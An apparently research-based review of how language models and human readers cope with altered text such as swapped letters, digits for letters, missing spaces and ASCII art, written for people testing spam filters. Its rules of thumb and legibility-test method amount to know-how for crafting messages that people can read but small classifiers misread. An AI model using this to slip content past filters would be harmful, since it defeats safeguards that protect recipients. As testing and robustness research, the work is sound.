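Token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original sequence into the altered one. Turning the single token "refund" into re, f, fund takes one replacement and two insertions, so the distance is 3. Edit distance also detects changes that don't affect the fragmentation rate (tokens per word). For example, if "from" becomes "form" and each word is a single token, the fragmentation rate stays the same but the edit distance is 1.

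Tao and colleagues used this distance to compare replacing characters with deleting words. At a noise rate of 10%, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The overall gap mentioned earlier is larger because it compares the two at equal noise rates, and a text has several times as many characters as words.

The effect also depends on where the edits fall. When Tao and colleagues altered the same share of characters in runs of 12 instead of one at a time, the distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36. A long run damages fewer words than scattered edits do. A tester who reports only that "5% of characters were changed" leaves out how the edits were distributed, which affects the result.

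Some researchers measure characters per token, which falls as words break into more tokens. In the BPE example, it drops from 6 for "refund" to 2.3 for "reffund". *Broken-Token* (2025) used the tokenisers of Qwen-3 and GPT-4o to compare ordinary prompts with disguised versions, including some with digits in place of letters. The averages differed by far more than chance could explain. The measure could still miss some altered messages, because one broken word in a long email would barely change it.

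None of these measures shows how much a change affects the model. Tao and colleagues found that at the same token edit distance, an edit to a whole word moved a model's internal representation about three times as far as an edit to a character. Deleting a word removes its meaning, but the model may still recover a misspelled word from what remains of it.

### How early layers put a word together

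A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position and layer is the model's representation of the text there. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. In most generative models, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. If the model receives "re", "f" and "fund", the vector for "fund" is the first that can combine all three.

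Researchers call the process of combining pieces into words detokenisation. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They split words that are normally a single token into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which vocabulary item had the vector closest to that of the last piece. In layer 15 of 32, it was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

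The test was then repeated with typing errors, so that each word had two neighbouring letters swapped, a letter missing or an extra letter. The best single layer now matched only about 40% of the words with their correct spellings, although 66% matched in at least one layer. The model apparently handles unusual tokens more easily when the letters are correct.

Words that always need several tokens have no vocabulary vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt and had the model repeat the word. With vectors from the best layers, the model reproduced the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

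Feucht and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single vector. Accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. This suggests that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

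The fading is too unreliable to show whether a model combined a particular word's tokens into a unit. Feucht and colleagues used it to list token sequences that a model seemed to treat as units. On Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences listed for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, but the list contained only a small fraction of all such words in the text. For the newer Llama 3, the figure was only 5%.

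### What interventions show

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers test whether a component matters by changing what it does and seeing what happens to the output.

Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for the feedforward updates that contained the full word. Removing those updates cut the recovery rate from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference. The researchers also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split, and it answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the updates for the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random updates.

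Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and the feedforward network more precisely in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They scored each split word by how closely the vector of its last piece, near the end of the model, resembled the vector for the same word as a single token. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They then paired splits that shared a piece but had very different scores, such as "po" + "or" (0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48).

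The last piece is identical in such a pair, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output from the successful word into the failed one at Layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero). This closed 53% of the gap between the two scores and moved the model's representation towards "poor" instead of "error". The same operation on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

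Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which scored 0.94, and "fo" + "od", which scored 0.51. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention seems to pass along a signal about the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines that signal with the last piece to form the word.

The two studies disagree about how this last step works. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually strengthened the feedforward output and found that the score rose smoothly, with no point at which the word suddenly appeared. They take this as evidence against a simple lookup.

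The division of labour held in all 12 models tested, which came from eight families. Models in which attention uses the distance between tokens finished most of the assembly within one to five layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each position in the text took five to ten. Words split into more pieces also needed more layers. In Llama 2, two-piece words needed about two layers and six-piece words about six.

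### When assembly fails

A model can misread a word even when the split looks sensible to a person. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A tester looking only at the pieces would probably have expected the opposite, since "advance" is a real word with nearly the same meaning.

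These failures change the model's next-token predictions. For the fifth of words with the highest scores, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

How well a model assembles a word from its tokens can already be detected in the early layers. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on Llama 2's Layer 2 vectors to separate the best-assembled fifth of words from the worst. Given one word from each group, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time when the words stood alone and 97% when they appeared in sentences. Leaving out the middle 60% of words made the task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, a tester with access to a model's internals could use such a probe to find altered words worth checking.

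This evidence has two gaps for anyone testing a spam filter. Busigin and Pinter used only correctly spelled words that the tokeniser can represent as one token, so they did not test "reffund" or "r3fund". All these experiments on word assembly also used generative models, whereas many small classifiers are based on BERT. In BERT, information moves in both directions, so the last piece of a word has no special advantage and assembly may work differently.

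### Correct letters in unusual tokens

A misspelling changes both the letters and the tokens. Researchers can separate the two effects with non-canonical tokenisation, in which the text stays the same but the model receives a valid split that its tokeniser would not normally produce. The pieces in the BPE example allow 11 ways to represent "refund", including re + fund, re + fu + nd and six single letters. Only the single token "refund" is canonical. Someone sending a message cannot choose one of the other ten, so researchers have to feed them directly to the model.

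Zheng and colleagues retokenised the prompts from 20 benchmarks, either at random or into single characters, and tested three models on them. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
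| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of these models had trained on such splits, so Qwen's results are striking. OLMo did much worse, although it is about the same size. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With random splits, Qwen lost less than 2 percentage points on one set of science questions but nearly 17 on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

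Some tasks became easier, so more tokens are not always worse for a model. Llama counted letters more accurately when it received them one at a time. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

Zheng and colleagues also found that Llama could repeat a word given in unusual tokens, correcting any typos, more than 90% of the time. But when they showed it a misspelled word beside a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens and asked which was misspelled, it did little better than guessing. The model has trouble telling an unusual split of "refund" from a spelling mistake.

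A model's training affects how it responds to these apparent mistakes. Models trained only to continue text tended to imitate them and produced words such as "haviin", while versions trained to follow instructions gave fluent answers to the same input. So a result for one version of a model may not apply to another with almost the same name.

These experiments were almost entirely in English, but Ghosh and Jyothi extended them to 27 languages and six tasks. Random splits cut average performance by about 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B. English usually lost less performance than the other languages, and languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces were more sensitive. A filter that handles altered English may do worse with altered Hungarian or Basque.

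The position of token boundaries affects performance even when the number of tokens barely changes. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test using splits with almost exactly as many tokens as the normal ones, and most of the loss remained. This is another reason not to rely on tokens per word alone.

### Reading scrambled words

Scrambling is a harder test because the letters are all present but in the wrong order. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters within each word of news sentences too recent for the models to have memorised, then asked several models to restore them. When the first and last letters stayed in place, the gaps between the strongest models were fairly small. When every letter could move, most models struggled, but GPT-4 still removed 95% of the character errors from text such as "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", which originally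 read "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters".

GPT-4 could also use scrambled text without first writing out a corrected version. On questions about the news sentences, the scrambled text helped it 87.8% as much as the unscrambled text did. On mathematics problems with scrambled wording, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. Many people would read such text very slowly, if they could read it at all. A model may therefore recover a word that readers cannot, so its success doesn't show that people can read the text.

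In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) followed scrambled words through three Llama models. They took words of at least ten letters and shuffled some of the inner letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for instance. They then compared the vector for the scrambled word's last token with the vector for the original word. The two vectors were unrelated at the input. By the last layer, they were almost identical when a quarter of the inner letters could be shuffled, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them could.

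The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, behaved differently with heavily scrambled words. Their similarity to the originals rose, then fell in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to treat them as unrelated words, but the drop could have other causes because the later layers also prepare the next prediction.

To find out how much the rest of the sentence helped, the researchers replaced some or all of the other words with underscores, which made surprisingly little difference to the similarity scores. By contrast, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) gives context an important role. It argues that scrambled English remains usable because few words share the same inner letters, and pairs that do, such as "form" and "from", occur in very different contexts.

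The two findings are compatible because "form" and "from" need context to show which was the original, while a scrambled ten-letter word rarely matches more than one word. Filters may therefore need context for the short words in a spam message more than Wei and colleagues' results suggest. For example, a filter needs the rest of "Claim your refund toady" to recover "today" from "toady".

### Why a large model may recover what a small classifier misses

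A filter and a chatbot can interpret the same message differently, even if both use subword tokens. One likely reason is that a large generative model has been trained on an enormous amount of web text, including many misspellings, while a small classifier may have learned its labels from a few thousand clean examples. The large model also has more capacity to store unusual forms. Cao and colleagues mention both training data and size as possible explanations for GPT-4's results, but they could not test either without access to the model's internals.

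The generative model can also write before it answers, so it might first restore "rnufed" to "refund" and then use the restored word. A typical classifier has to produce its label in one pass through its layers. The evidence that writing helps is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that models performed better on unusual tokens when they wrote a short answer than when they picked an option, perhaps because they could build on their own normally tokenised words. But Ghosh and Jyothi found larger drops in performance on short-answer tasks.

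Tests from 2026 give some support to the idea that larger models are less affected by these changes. Ghosh and Jyothi compared three sizes of Qwen3 on multilingual questions about a passage. Random splits caused a loss of 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 12.0% with 8 billion and 10.8% with 14 billion. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models that make quick decisions by introducing typing errors into 20% of the characters. The errors changed 16.0% of decisions in a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% in one with 9 billion.

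In the same audit, the effect depended heavily on the text. The model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 28% of its decisions on a set of short logical puzzles, where one word can reverse the answer. It changed no more than 3% on descriptions of patients who needed medical triage, because each description contained several clues that pointed the same way. A four-word message about a refund has little of this redundancy, so a model that misreads "refund" has few other clues to what the message is about.

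The type of model also seems to matter. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) compared generative models with encoder classifiers, the family that includes BERT, at identifying events in Bangla text. Noisy text lowered the score of XLM-R large, an encoder, by an average of 11.4 points out of 100, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a generative model, by 2.9. But the encoders did better without noise, so choosing a model by its accuracy on clean text would have favored the more fragile type. The generative models were also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of type.

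A model's size and its accuracy on clean text don't reliably predict how much typing errors will affect that individual model. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models could identify what a user wanted without being given training examples. Typing errors lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 26 percentage points among the 28 models that were reasonably accurate on clean text. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy of all, yet it lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its successor of the same size. The study used 500 messages and a single random set of errors, so the exact figures could shift, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

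These 2026 studies mostly test models that anyone can download, many of them small, and provide little evidence about the strongest commercial systems. GPT-4 could read severely scrambled text in 2023, so current commercial systems of similar or greater strength can probably read most of the altered words in the catalogue. A spam filter that must process millions of emails cheaply is more likely to resemble the small models tested.

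### Layout and pictures made of characters

Changes of layout cause a different problem. The letters or symbols may all be intact, but the reader relies on where they stand on the page, and a token sequence has no second dimension. The capital "F" from the catalogue shows what gets lost:

```
#####
#
###
#
#
```

A reader sees at once that the left-hand signs form a vertical line. In the stored text, these signs are the 1st, 7th, 9th, 13th and 15th characters. The steps between them are 6, 2, 4 and 2 because the rows have different lengths. If every row were padded with spaces to a width of five, each sign would be six characters after the one above it. A model that received single characters could then find vertical neighbours by looking a fixed distance back.

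Subword tokens remove even that regularity. A tokeniser may turn "#####" into one token and "###" into another, and may also turn a run of spaces into a single token. To find the character below the fourth one in the top row, the model must have learned how many characters each token contains, and then count from the last line break. The tokens still encode the layout, but only implicitly. The same applies to words written in columns, such as the two-column "refund" and "today" in the catalogue.

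Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) measured how well models recognize pictures made of text characters, using *ASCIIEval*, a benchmark of 3,526 pictures drawn by artists. The model chooses which of four things each picture shows, so guessing would score 25%. People averaged 98.33% on samples of 100 pictures. In a later version of the study, GPT-5 scored highest among models given the pictures as text, almost 20 percentage points above DeepSeek-V3, the best downloadable model, but still far below people.

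Most other models did little better than chance. Jia and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on written explanations of what the parts of each picture showed. Its accuracy rose from 28.28% to 35.66%, enough for fifth place. They suspect tokenisation is the main obstacle, because it groups neighbouring characters without regard to the rows above and below. They did not test this directly, for example by giving a model the same pictures one character at a time.

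Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar four-choice test, *ASCIIBench*, with 5,135 pictures. They gave some models each picture both as text and as an image. The scores are averages across categories, so common subjects don't dominate.

| Model | Picture as text | Picture as image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.0% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2% | 76.9% |
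| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33.8% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0% | Not tested |

Seeing the image raised the scores of GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 20 percentage points. It made hardly any difference to GPT-4o, which is surprising for an older model. One possible reason is that Luo and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, which left little room for a model to work through a picture row by row. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the drawings, since they came from a public website. In most cases, giving the models both the text and the image did not improve on the image alone.

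Models may do better with simpler layouts. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) used plain grids that show objects' relative positions. Its models interpreted these grids well but had trouble drawing them from a written description.

Neither picture benchmark includes a model released in 2026, so today's best systems may score considerably higher. The benchmarks also use drawings of things such as animals and aircraft, and Jia and colleagues removed any words from theirs, so a high score would not show that a model can read "refund" in letters made of hash signs. To test that, someone has to draw the word and give it to the system, as text if the system passes text to the model and as an image if it works from screenshots.

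## Predicting whether people can still read it

For many of the visible changes in the catalogue, psychologists have tested how well people read the changed text, often by tracking their eyes. A reader's eyes move along a line in short jumps and pause for about a quarter of a second between them. Difficult text leads to longer pauses, shorter jumps and more backward jumps.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Identifying a word means working out, for example, that "refnud" stands for "refund". Reading speed is how quickly someone gets through the text. Comprehension is understanding the message, which a reader can often do without identifying every word. Someone who gives up on the last word of "Claim your refund tdoay" still knows the message is about a refund.

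### Identifying words and reading them quickly

In *Reading without spaces*, Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2019) measured both identification and speed. They showed French speakers seven-word sentences. Some had no spaces, some had two neighbouring consonants swapped in the middle of each of three words, and some had both changes. Thirty-two people read the sentences silently and rated their difficulty, and 20 others read them aloud. The accuracy figures cover only the three words in each sentence that could have swapped letters.

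| Text | Silent reading time per sentence | Words read aloud correctly | Difficulty (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 seconds | 98.8% | 1 |
| Letters swapped | 2.1 seconds | 94.3% | 19 |
| Spaces removed | 3.2 seconds | 85.3% | 30 |
| Both | 3.5 seconds | 69.8% | 69 |

Swapping letters and removing spaces together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Swapped letters alone lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and missing spaces alone by 13.5, but the combination lowered it by 29. A tester who finds that readers cope with each change separately can't assume they will cope with both at once.

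The people reading aloud had four seconds for each sentence. Reading seven words in that time requires 105 words a minute, slightly faster than their average of 103 without spaces, so some of the errors were probably words they didn't reach in time. A recognition rate, the share of readers who correctly report the intended words, can depend heavily on how long they have to look.

### Letters in the wrong order

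According to a message that spread online in the early 2000s, researchers at Cambridge University had found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, point out that nobody at the university had done such research. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge shows that the rule fails when the inner letters move further. "Rrceaesh" and "Scenecis" keep the first and last letters of "research" and "Sciences" but are much harder to read than the words in the original message.

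Rayner and colleagues asked 30 students to read 80 sentences in which about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped. Reading speed depended on where in the word the letters were swapped.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
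| At the start | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

These losses would probably be larger for a message in which every word is altered, since most words in the experiment were normal. The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few words, which a comprehension test alone would not have shown.

One family of theories explains this tolerance by proposing that the brain records which letters come before which others, rather than each letter's exact position. "Refund" has 15 such pairs, such as "r before e" and "u before n". "Refnud" changes only one of them, while "rnufed" changes six. In some versions of the theory, the spaces around a word also form pairs with its letters. "Erfund" then loses the pair made by the opening space and the "r", which would help explain why swaps at the edges of a word make it harder to read than swaps in the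 middle. The pairs alone don't explain why swaps at the start have a larger effect than swaps at the end.

Words with wrong letters are harder to read than words with swapped letters. Rayner and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when some letters inside a word were replaced with similar-looking ones, as in "pncblem" for "problem". Reading time tripled when the replacements looked different ("prkylem") and quadrupled when different-looking replacements came at the start of the word ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered in every case except when the replacements were similar-looking and inside the word.

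Wrong letters slow readers more than swapped ones, which would not happen if readers simply guessed words from the rest of the sentence. Readers evidently need most of the right letters too, so "refnud", which swaps two letters of "refund", should be easier to read than "refubd", which replaces one.

### Missing and extra spaces

Removing the spaces between words reduces reading speed by 30% to 50%, according to research reviewed by Veldre, Drieghe and Andrews. In the French experiment, silent reading speed fell by 41%. Even so, *Low Vision Reading Speed* (Sass, Legge and Lee, 2006) notes that people with normal sight can often read unspaced text at more than 100 words a minute.

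A 1998 study by Rayner, Fischer and Pollatsek found that missing spaces interfere with both eye movements and word identification. In normal text, a reader can see where the next word starts and ends before looking directly at it, and uses this to aim the next eye movement. The French readers' eyes first landed about a third of the way into a word when the text had spaces, but only about a quarter of the way in when it didn't. Without spaces, readers seem to need to identify a word before they know where it ends. Missing spaces interfere most with rare words, so an unfamiliar company name in an unspaced message may be harder to pick out than "refund".

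Context helps people read text without spaces, though perhaps less than expected. In *Reading without spaces revisited*, an earlier experiment by the same French group, people read grammatical sentences and the same words in random order. Scrambling the words worsened some measures of reading more when the spaces were missing, but it also made normally spaced text harder to read.

*Reading unspaced text* (1994) reports only a modest loss of speed, and readers understood the passages as well without spaces as with them. Studies disagree mainly about how much reading slows, so a tester who only needs to know whether people can understand "Claimyourrefundtoday" can be fairly confident that most fluent readers will.

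Adding space between letters reduces crowding, the interference between neighbouring letters that makes each one harder to identify, especially away from the centre of vision. But it also spreads a word further into the blurry edges of vision, so the reader takes in fewer letters at a glance. Yu, Cheung and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of letter spacing on visual span and reading speed*, found that reading speed closely followed the number of letters people could recognise without moving their eyes.

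*Subtle Increases in Interletter Spacing Facilitate the Encoding of Words* describes three studies in which people recognised single words faster with about 1.2 points (roughly 0.4 millimetres) of extra space between letters. Typing a space between letters, as in "r e f u n d", adds much more, usually at least 3 points in 12-point text.

Widely spaced letters are harder to read when the gaps between words are no wider than those between letters, because readers also lose the word boundaries, as they would in unspaced text. Doubling or tripling the gaps between words restores the boundaries and removes most of the slowdown. A single space inside a word, as in "re fund", creates a false boundary, but none of these experiments tested that change.

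### Digits and alternating capitals

People recognise "R", "r" and a handwritten "r" as the same letter. Psychologists call this an abstract letter identity because it doesn't depend on the letter's exact shape. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008) tested whether a digit that looks like a letter can activate that identity.

They showed students a string such as "M4T3R14L" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice it consciously. The normal word "MATERIAL" followed, and the students pressed a button to say whether this second string was a real word. If the first string had already activated "material" in the brain, the students should answer faster.

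| First string, before "MATERIAL" | Average response time |
|---|---|
| The same word | 558 milliseconds |
| Digits that look like the missing letters (M4T3R14L) | 563 milliseconds |
| Symbols that look like the missing letters | 556 milliseconds |
| Symbols that don't | 581 milliseconds |
| Digits that don't (M6T2R76L) | 599 milliseconds |
| Wrong letters (MOTURUOL) | 607 milliseconds |

These times come from the second of two experiments, which had 24 students. The first, with 28, also found almost no difference between the normal word and its look-alike versions. None of the students already knew this kind of spelling, so the effect doesn't depend on practice. Wrong letters interfered more with reading than wrong digits, perhaps because letters suggest other words. If so, "r3fund" should be easier to read than "rofund".

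The experiment doesn't show that people can read such words at full speed. The students always saw the normal word right after, and never had to work out "M4T3R14L" by itself. When people read whole sentences, digits do slow them down, especially at the start of a word, and more than look-alike symbols do. The experiment's words were also all in capitals, and a 3 looks more like "E" than "e", so the results apply better to "R3FUND" than to "r3fund".

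Alternating capitals keep every letter's identity and position, so "rEfUnD" should remain easy to identify. However, *Reading sentences of words with rotated letters* (Blythe, Juhasz and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which mixed case slowed readers down, so readers apparently also benefit from a word's familiar appearance.

### Vertical and rotated text

Vertical text can have upright letters stacked one above another, as on some shop signs, or whole lines turned sideways. *Comparing reading speed for horizontal and vertical English text* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2010) found that people read horizontal text 139% faster than stacked letters and 81% faster than sideways lines. They therefore read stacked text at about 42% of their horizontal speed and sideways text at about 55%.

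The slowdown corresponded closely to a drop in how many letters people could recognise at a glance, both for blocks of text and for words shown one after another on the screen. Unfamiliar eye movements are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Blythe and colleagues rotated each letter in place and kept the line horizontal. Twenty-eight people read 70 sentences, taking an average of 3.5 seconds per sentence when the letters were upright.

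| Angle of the letters | All anticlockwise | All clockwise | Alternating directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 4.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| 60 degrees | 5.9 seconds | 6.5 seconds | 11.0 seconds |

When letters were tilted 60 degrees, text took nearly twice as long to read if they leaned in alternating directions than if they all leaned the same way, even though each letter was equally far from upright. This suggests that readers process neighbouring letters together, so the angle between letters matters as well as the tilt of each one.

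The readers answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly. However, each person had only about two questions for each of the seven layouts, so the average could hide a loss of comprehension in the hardest layout.

Earlier research on single words had found that rotation below about 45 degrees had little effect, but in these sentences even 30 degrees slowed people down. At larger angles, readers may have to rotate the word in their minds. *Investigating the Impact of Presentation Format on Reading Ability* (2025) describes a patient with posterior cortical atrophy, a disease that damages the back of the brain. The patient read words well at 50 degrees but very poorly at 90, perhaps because the disease had impaired this mental rotation.

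### How readers and scripts differ

Most of these figures come from young adults at universities reading their first language. In the French experiment, people with larger vocabularies and better spelling read unspaced sentences aloud faster and more accurately, but had no such advantage with normal spacing. Second-language readers often know fewer words, so they will probably have more trouble with missing spaces, even if they read ordinary text well.

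Older people can also read altered text, but some changes affect them more than younger people. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* found that older adults still understood words with swapped letters and, like younger adults, had the most trouble when the swap was at the start of a word. *Eye movements of older and younger readers when reading unspaced text*, by Rayner, Yang and colleagues, found that missing spaces caused much more difficulty for older readers than for younger ones.

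Dyslexia takes several forms, so no single prediction covers all readers who have it. Slightly wider letter spacing has helped some children with dyslexia recognise words, although findings on the overall benefit are mixed. People with letter position dyslexia mix up the order of letters in correctly spelled words. *Letter Position Dyslexia in Fingerspelling* (2026) examined two people with this condition. In words where either kind of error could produce another real word, they made 83 errors with middle letters and seven with first or last letters. Such a reader might read "from" as "form" even in unaltered text, so swaps of middle letters that most people can read through could affect them quite differently.

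The effect of spacing also depends on what people are used to. Thai has no spaces between words, yet *Eye movements of second language learners*, a study of people reading Chinese as a second language, cites evidence that native Thai readers read faster with spaces added. In Japanese, added spaces help people read text in a syllabic script but not text that also contains Chinese characters. *Effects of Spacing on Sentence Reading in Chinese* found that people spent less time on individual words with spaces around them, but took 3.16 seconds to read a whole sentence either way.

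Letters within a Persian word often join, so removing the spaces between words can change how the text looks more than it would in English. *Manipulating Interword and Interletter Spacing in Cursive Script* found that readers still understood such sentences but read them much more slowly, and it compares the task to solving a visual puzzle. A tester therefore can't assume that an English result holds for another script, even for the same change.

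### What a screen reader does with altered text

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that turns stored text into speech or braille. It works from code points, much as a language model does, so the user can't use the shapes that make an altered word easy for sighted people to read. It may read "R3fund" as "r three fund", and "r e f u n d" as six separate letters. With the mathematical letters in "𝐫𝐞𝐟𝐮𝐧𝐝", some programs announce a long name for each character and others skip the word. Screen readers read the large "F" made of hash signs as a list of symbols or say nothing.

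Changes that sighted readers don't notice can also cause problems for people who use screen readers. A Cyrillic "е" or a zero-width space may make a screen reader mispronounce "refund" or split it in two. Many screen readers don't announce bold unless the user asks for it, so if only bold type marks the important words in a carrier text, a listener may hear an ordinary sentence. A blind student may be unable to read an image of text, like those *AIRRI* makes from reading material, unless someone adds a description or the software can extract the words.

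If a web page tilts its letters through styling alone, a screen reader reads them normally because the stored text is unchanged. Results vary with the screen reader, the voice and the user's settings, so a tester should listen to the altered message on more than one screen reader.

### Rules of thumb

These rules apply to fluent, sighted adults who see the altered word in an otherwise readable sentence. The evidence on alternating capitals and turned text is mainly about speed, so it is less certain that people can still identify the words.

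- One swap inside a longer word will usually stay legible. The French readers still said 94% of such words correctly. The first letter should stay in place, because swaps there cost Rayner and colleagues' readers about three times as much speed as swaps inside the word.
- Swapping letters is safer than replacing them with other letters. If a replacement is necessary, it should look like the original and come inside the word, since this was the only kind in the 1975 experiment that didn't harm comprehension.
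- A few digits or symbols are likely to stay legible if they closely resemble the letters they replace. Perea and colleagues found that the advantage shrank sharply when the resemblance was missing.
- Alternating capitals will probably stay legible, because every letter keeps its identity and place. The experiments that Blythe and colleagues cite suggest that people will read them more slowly.
- A short message without spaces should stay legible if its words are common. Rare words and names are a greater risk, given the 1998 finding about word frequency.
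- Spaced-out letters need clearly wider gaps between the words. Otherwise the reader has to find the word boundaries, the same task that slows people down in unspaced text.
- Letters tilted by 30 degrees should stay legible, preferably all in the same direction. Stacked letters are better kept to a word or two, because they cut reading speed by more than half.
- A combination of changes needs its own test. Mirault and colleagues found that swapped letters and missing spaces together left readers unable to say three words in ten correctly within the time limit.

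## Running a legibility test

Rules of thumb help a tester choose which altered messages to try, but only a test with readers can show whether people can read a particular one. In the basic test, people who have never seen the original look at the altered message on a screen and type what they think it says, and the tester counts how many got it right. The main difficulty is hiding the answer from readers, who can pick it up from the instructions, an earlier question or the rest of the sentence.

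### Messages and readers

Testers are poor judges of how readable their own messages are. Koriat and Bjork (2005) describe an experiment by Kelley and Jacoby in which people predicted how hard others would find an anagram. People who had just solved the anagram predicted this quite well, but predictions made with the solution in view were much less accurate. A tester who has just turned "refund" into "rnufed" also has the solution in view.

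Knowing the answer also changes how clear something seems. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013), in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, played people distorted speech along with written text. The text had the strongest effect on how clear the speech seemed when it appeared before the speech.

Each reader should therefore see only one version of a message. Suppose a test has four versions of "Claim your refund today": unaltered, with a digit, with swapped letters and with extra spaces. The tester can divide readers into four groups, give each group a different version, and rotate the versions for the next message. Over four messages, every reader sees every kind of change. The test should include several messages because a single word may be unusually easy or hard to read.

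### Showing the message

Readers can see the message as live text or as a picture. Live text is closer to real use, but each device may draw it in a different font. A picture looks the same to everyone and stops people from pasting the altered word into the answer box, but the result applies only to that font and size. One compromise is to send the message to several real phones and computers, take screenshots, and show readers those at their original size.

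Image size alone can determine whether people can read a text. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested images that each contained two overlaid texts, one drawn in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people took part, and two of them read each image. At a width of 512 pixels, participants read 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones correctly. At 64 pixels, they read none of the outlined texts correctly but 98.7% of the shaded ones.

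The instructions told these readers to write only what they read, not to guess, and to leave the box empty if they could read nothing. That wording suits normally spelled text. But a careful reader shown "r3fund" might type it unchanged, and the tester wouldn't know whether they had recognised the word. Asking for the message "in normal spelling" avoids this. The tester should also turn off autocorrect in the answer box, because it might correct a word that the reader had only copied.

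İncidelen and colleagues set no time limit, which is reasonable for testing whether people can work out a text at all. But someone skimming an inbox may look at a message for only two seconds. To test for that, the tester can hide the message after two seconds and then ask what it said.

### Scoring the answers

Before scoring, the tester should remove differences that don't matter, such as capitalization and extra spaces. An exact match then shows whether the reader got the whole message. Two other scores give partial credit.

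Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score software that transcribes documents, and it works equally well for scoring people. Character error rate is the edit distance in characters divided by the length of the longer text.

Here are four possible answers to an altered version of "Claim your refund today":

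| Reader's answer | Exact match | Word error rate | Character error rate | "Refund" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim your refund today | Yes | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| claim you refund today | No | 25% | 4% | Yes |
| claim your fund today | No | 25% | 9% | No |
| claim refund | No | 50% | 48% | Yes |

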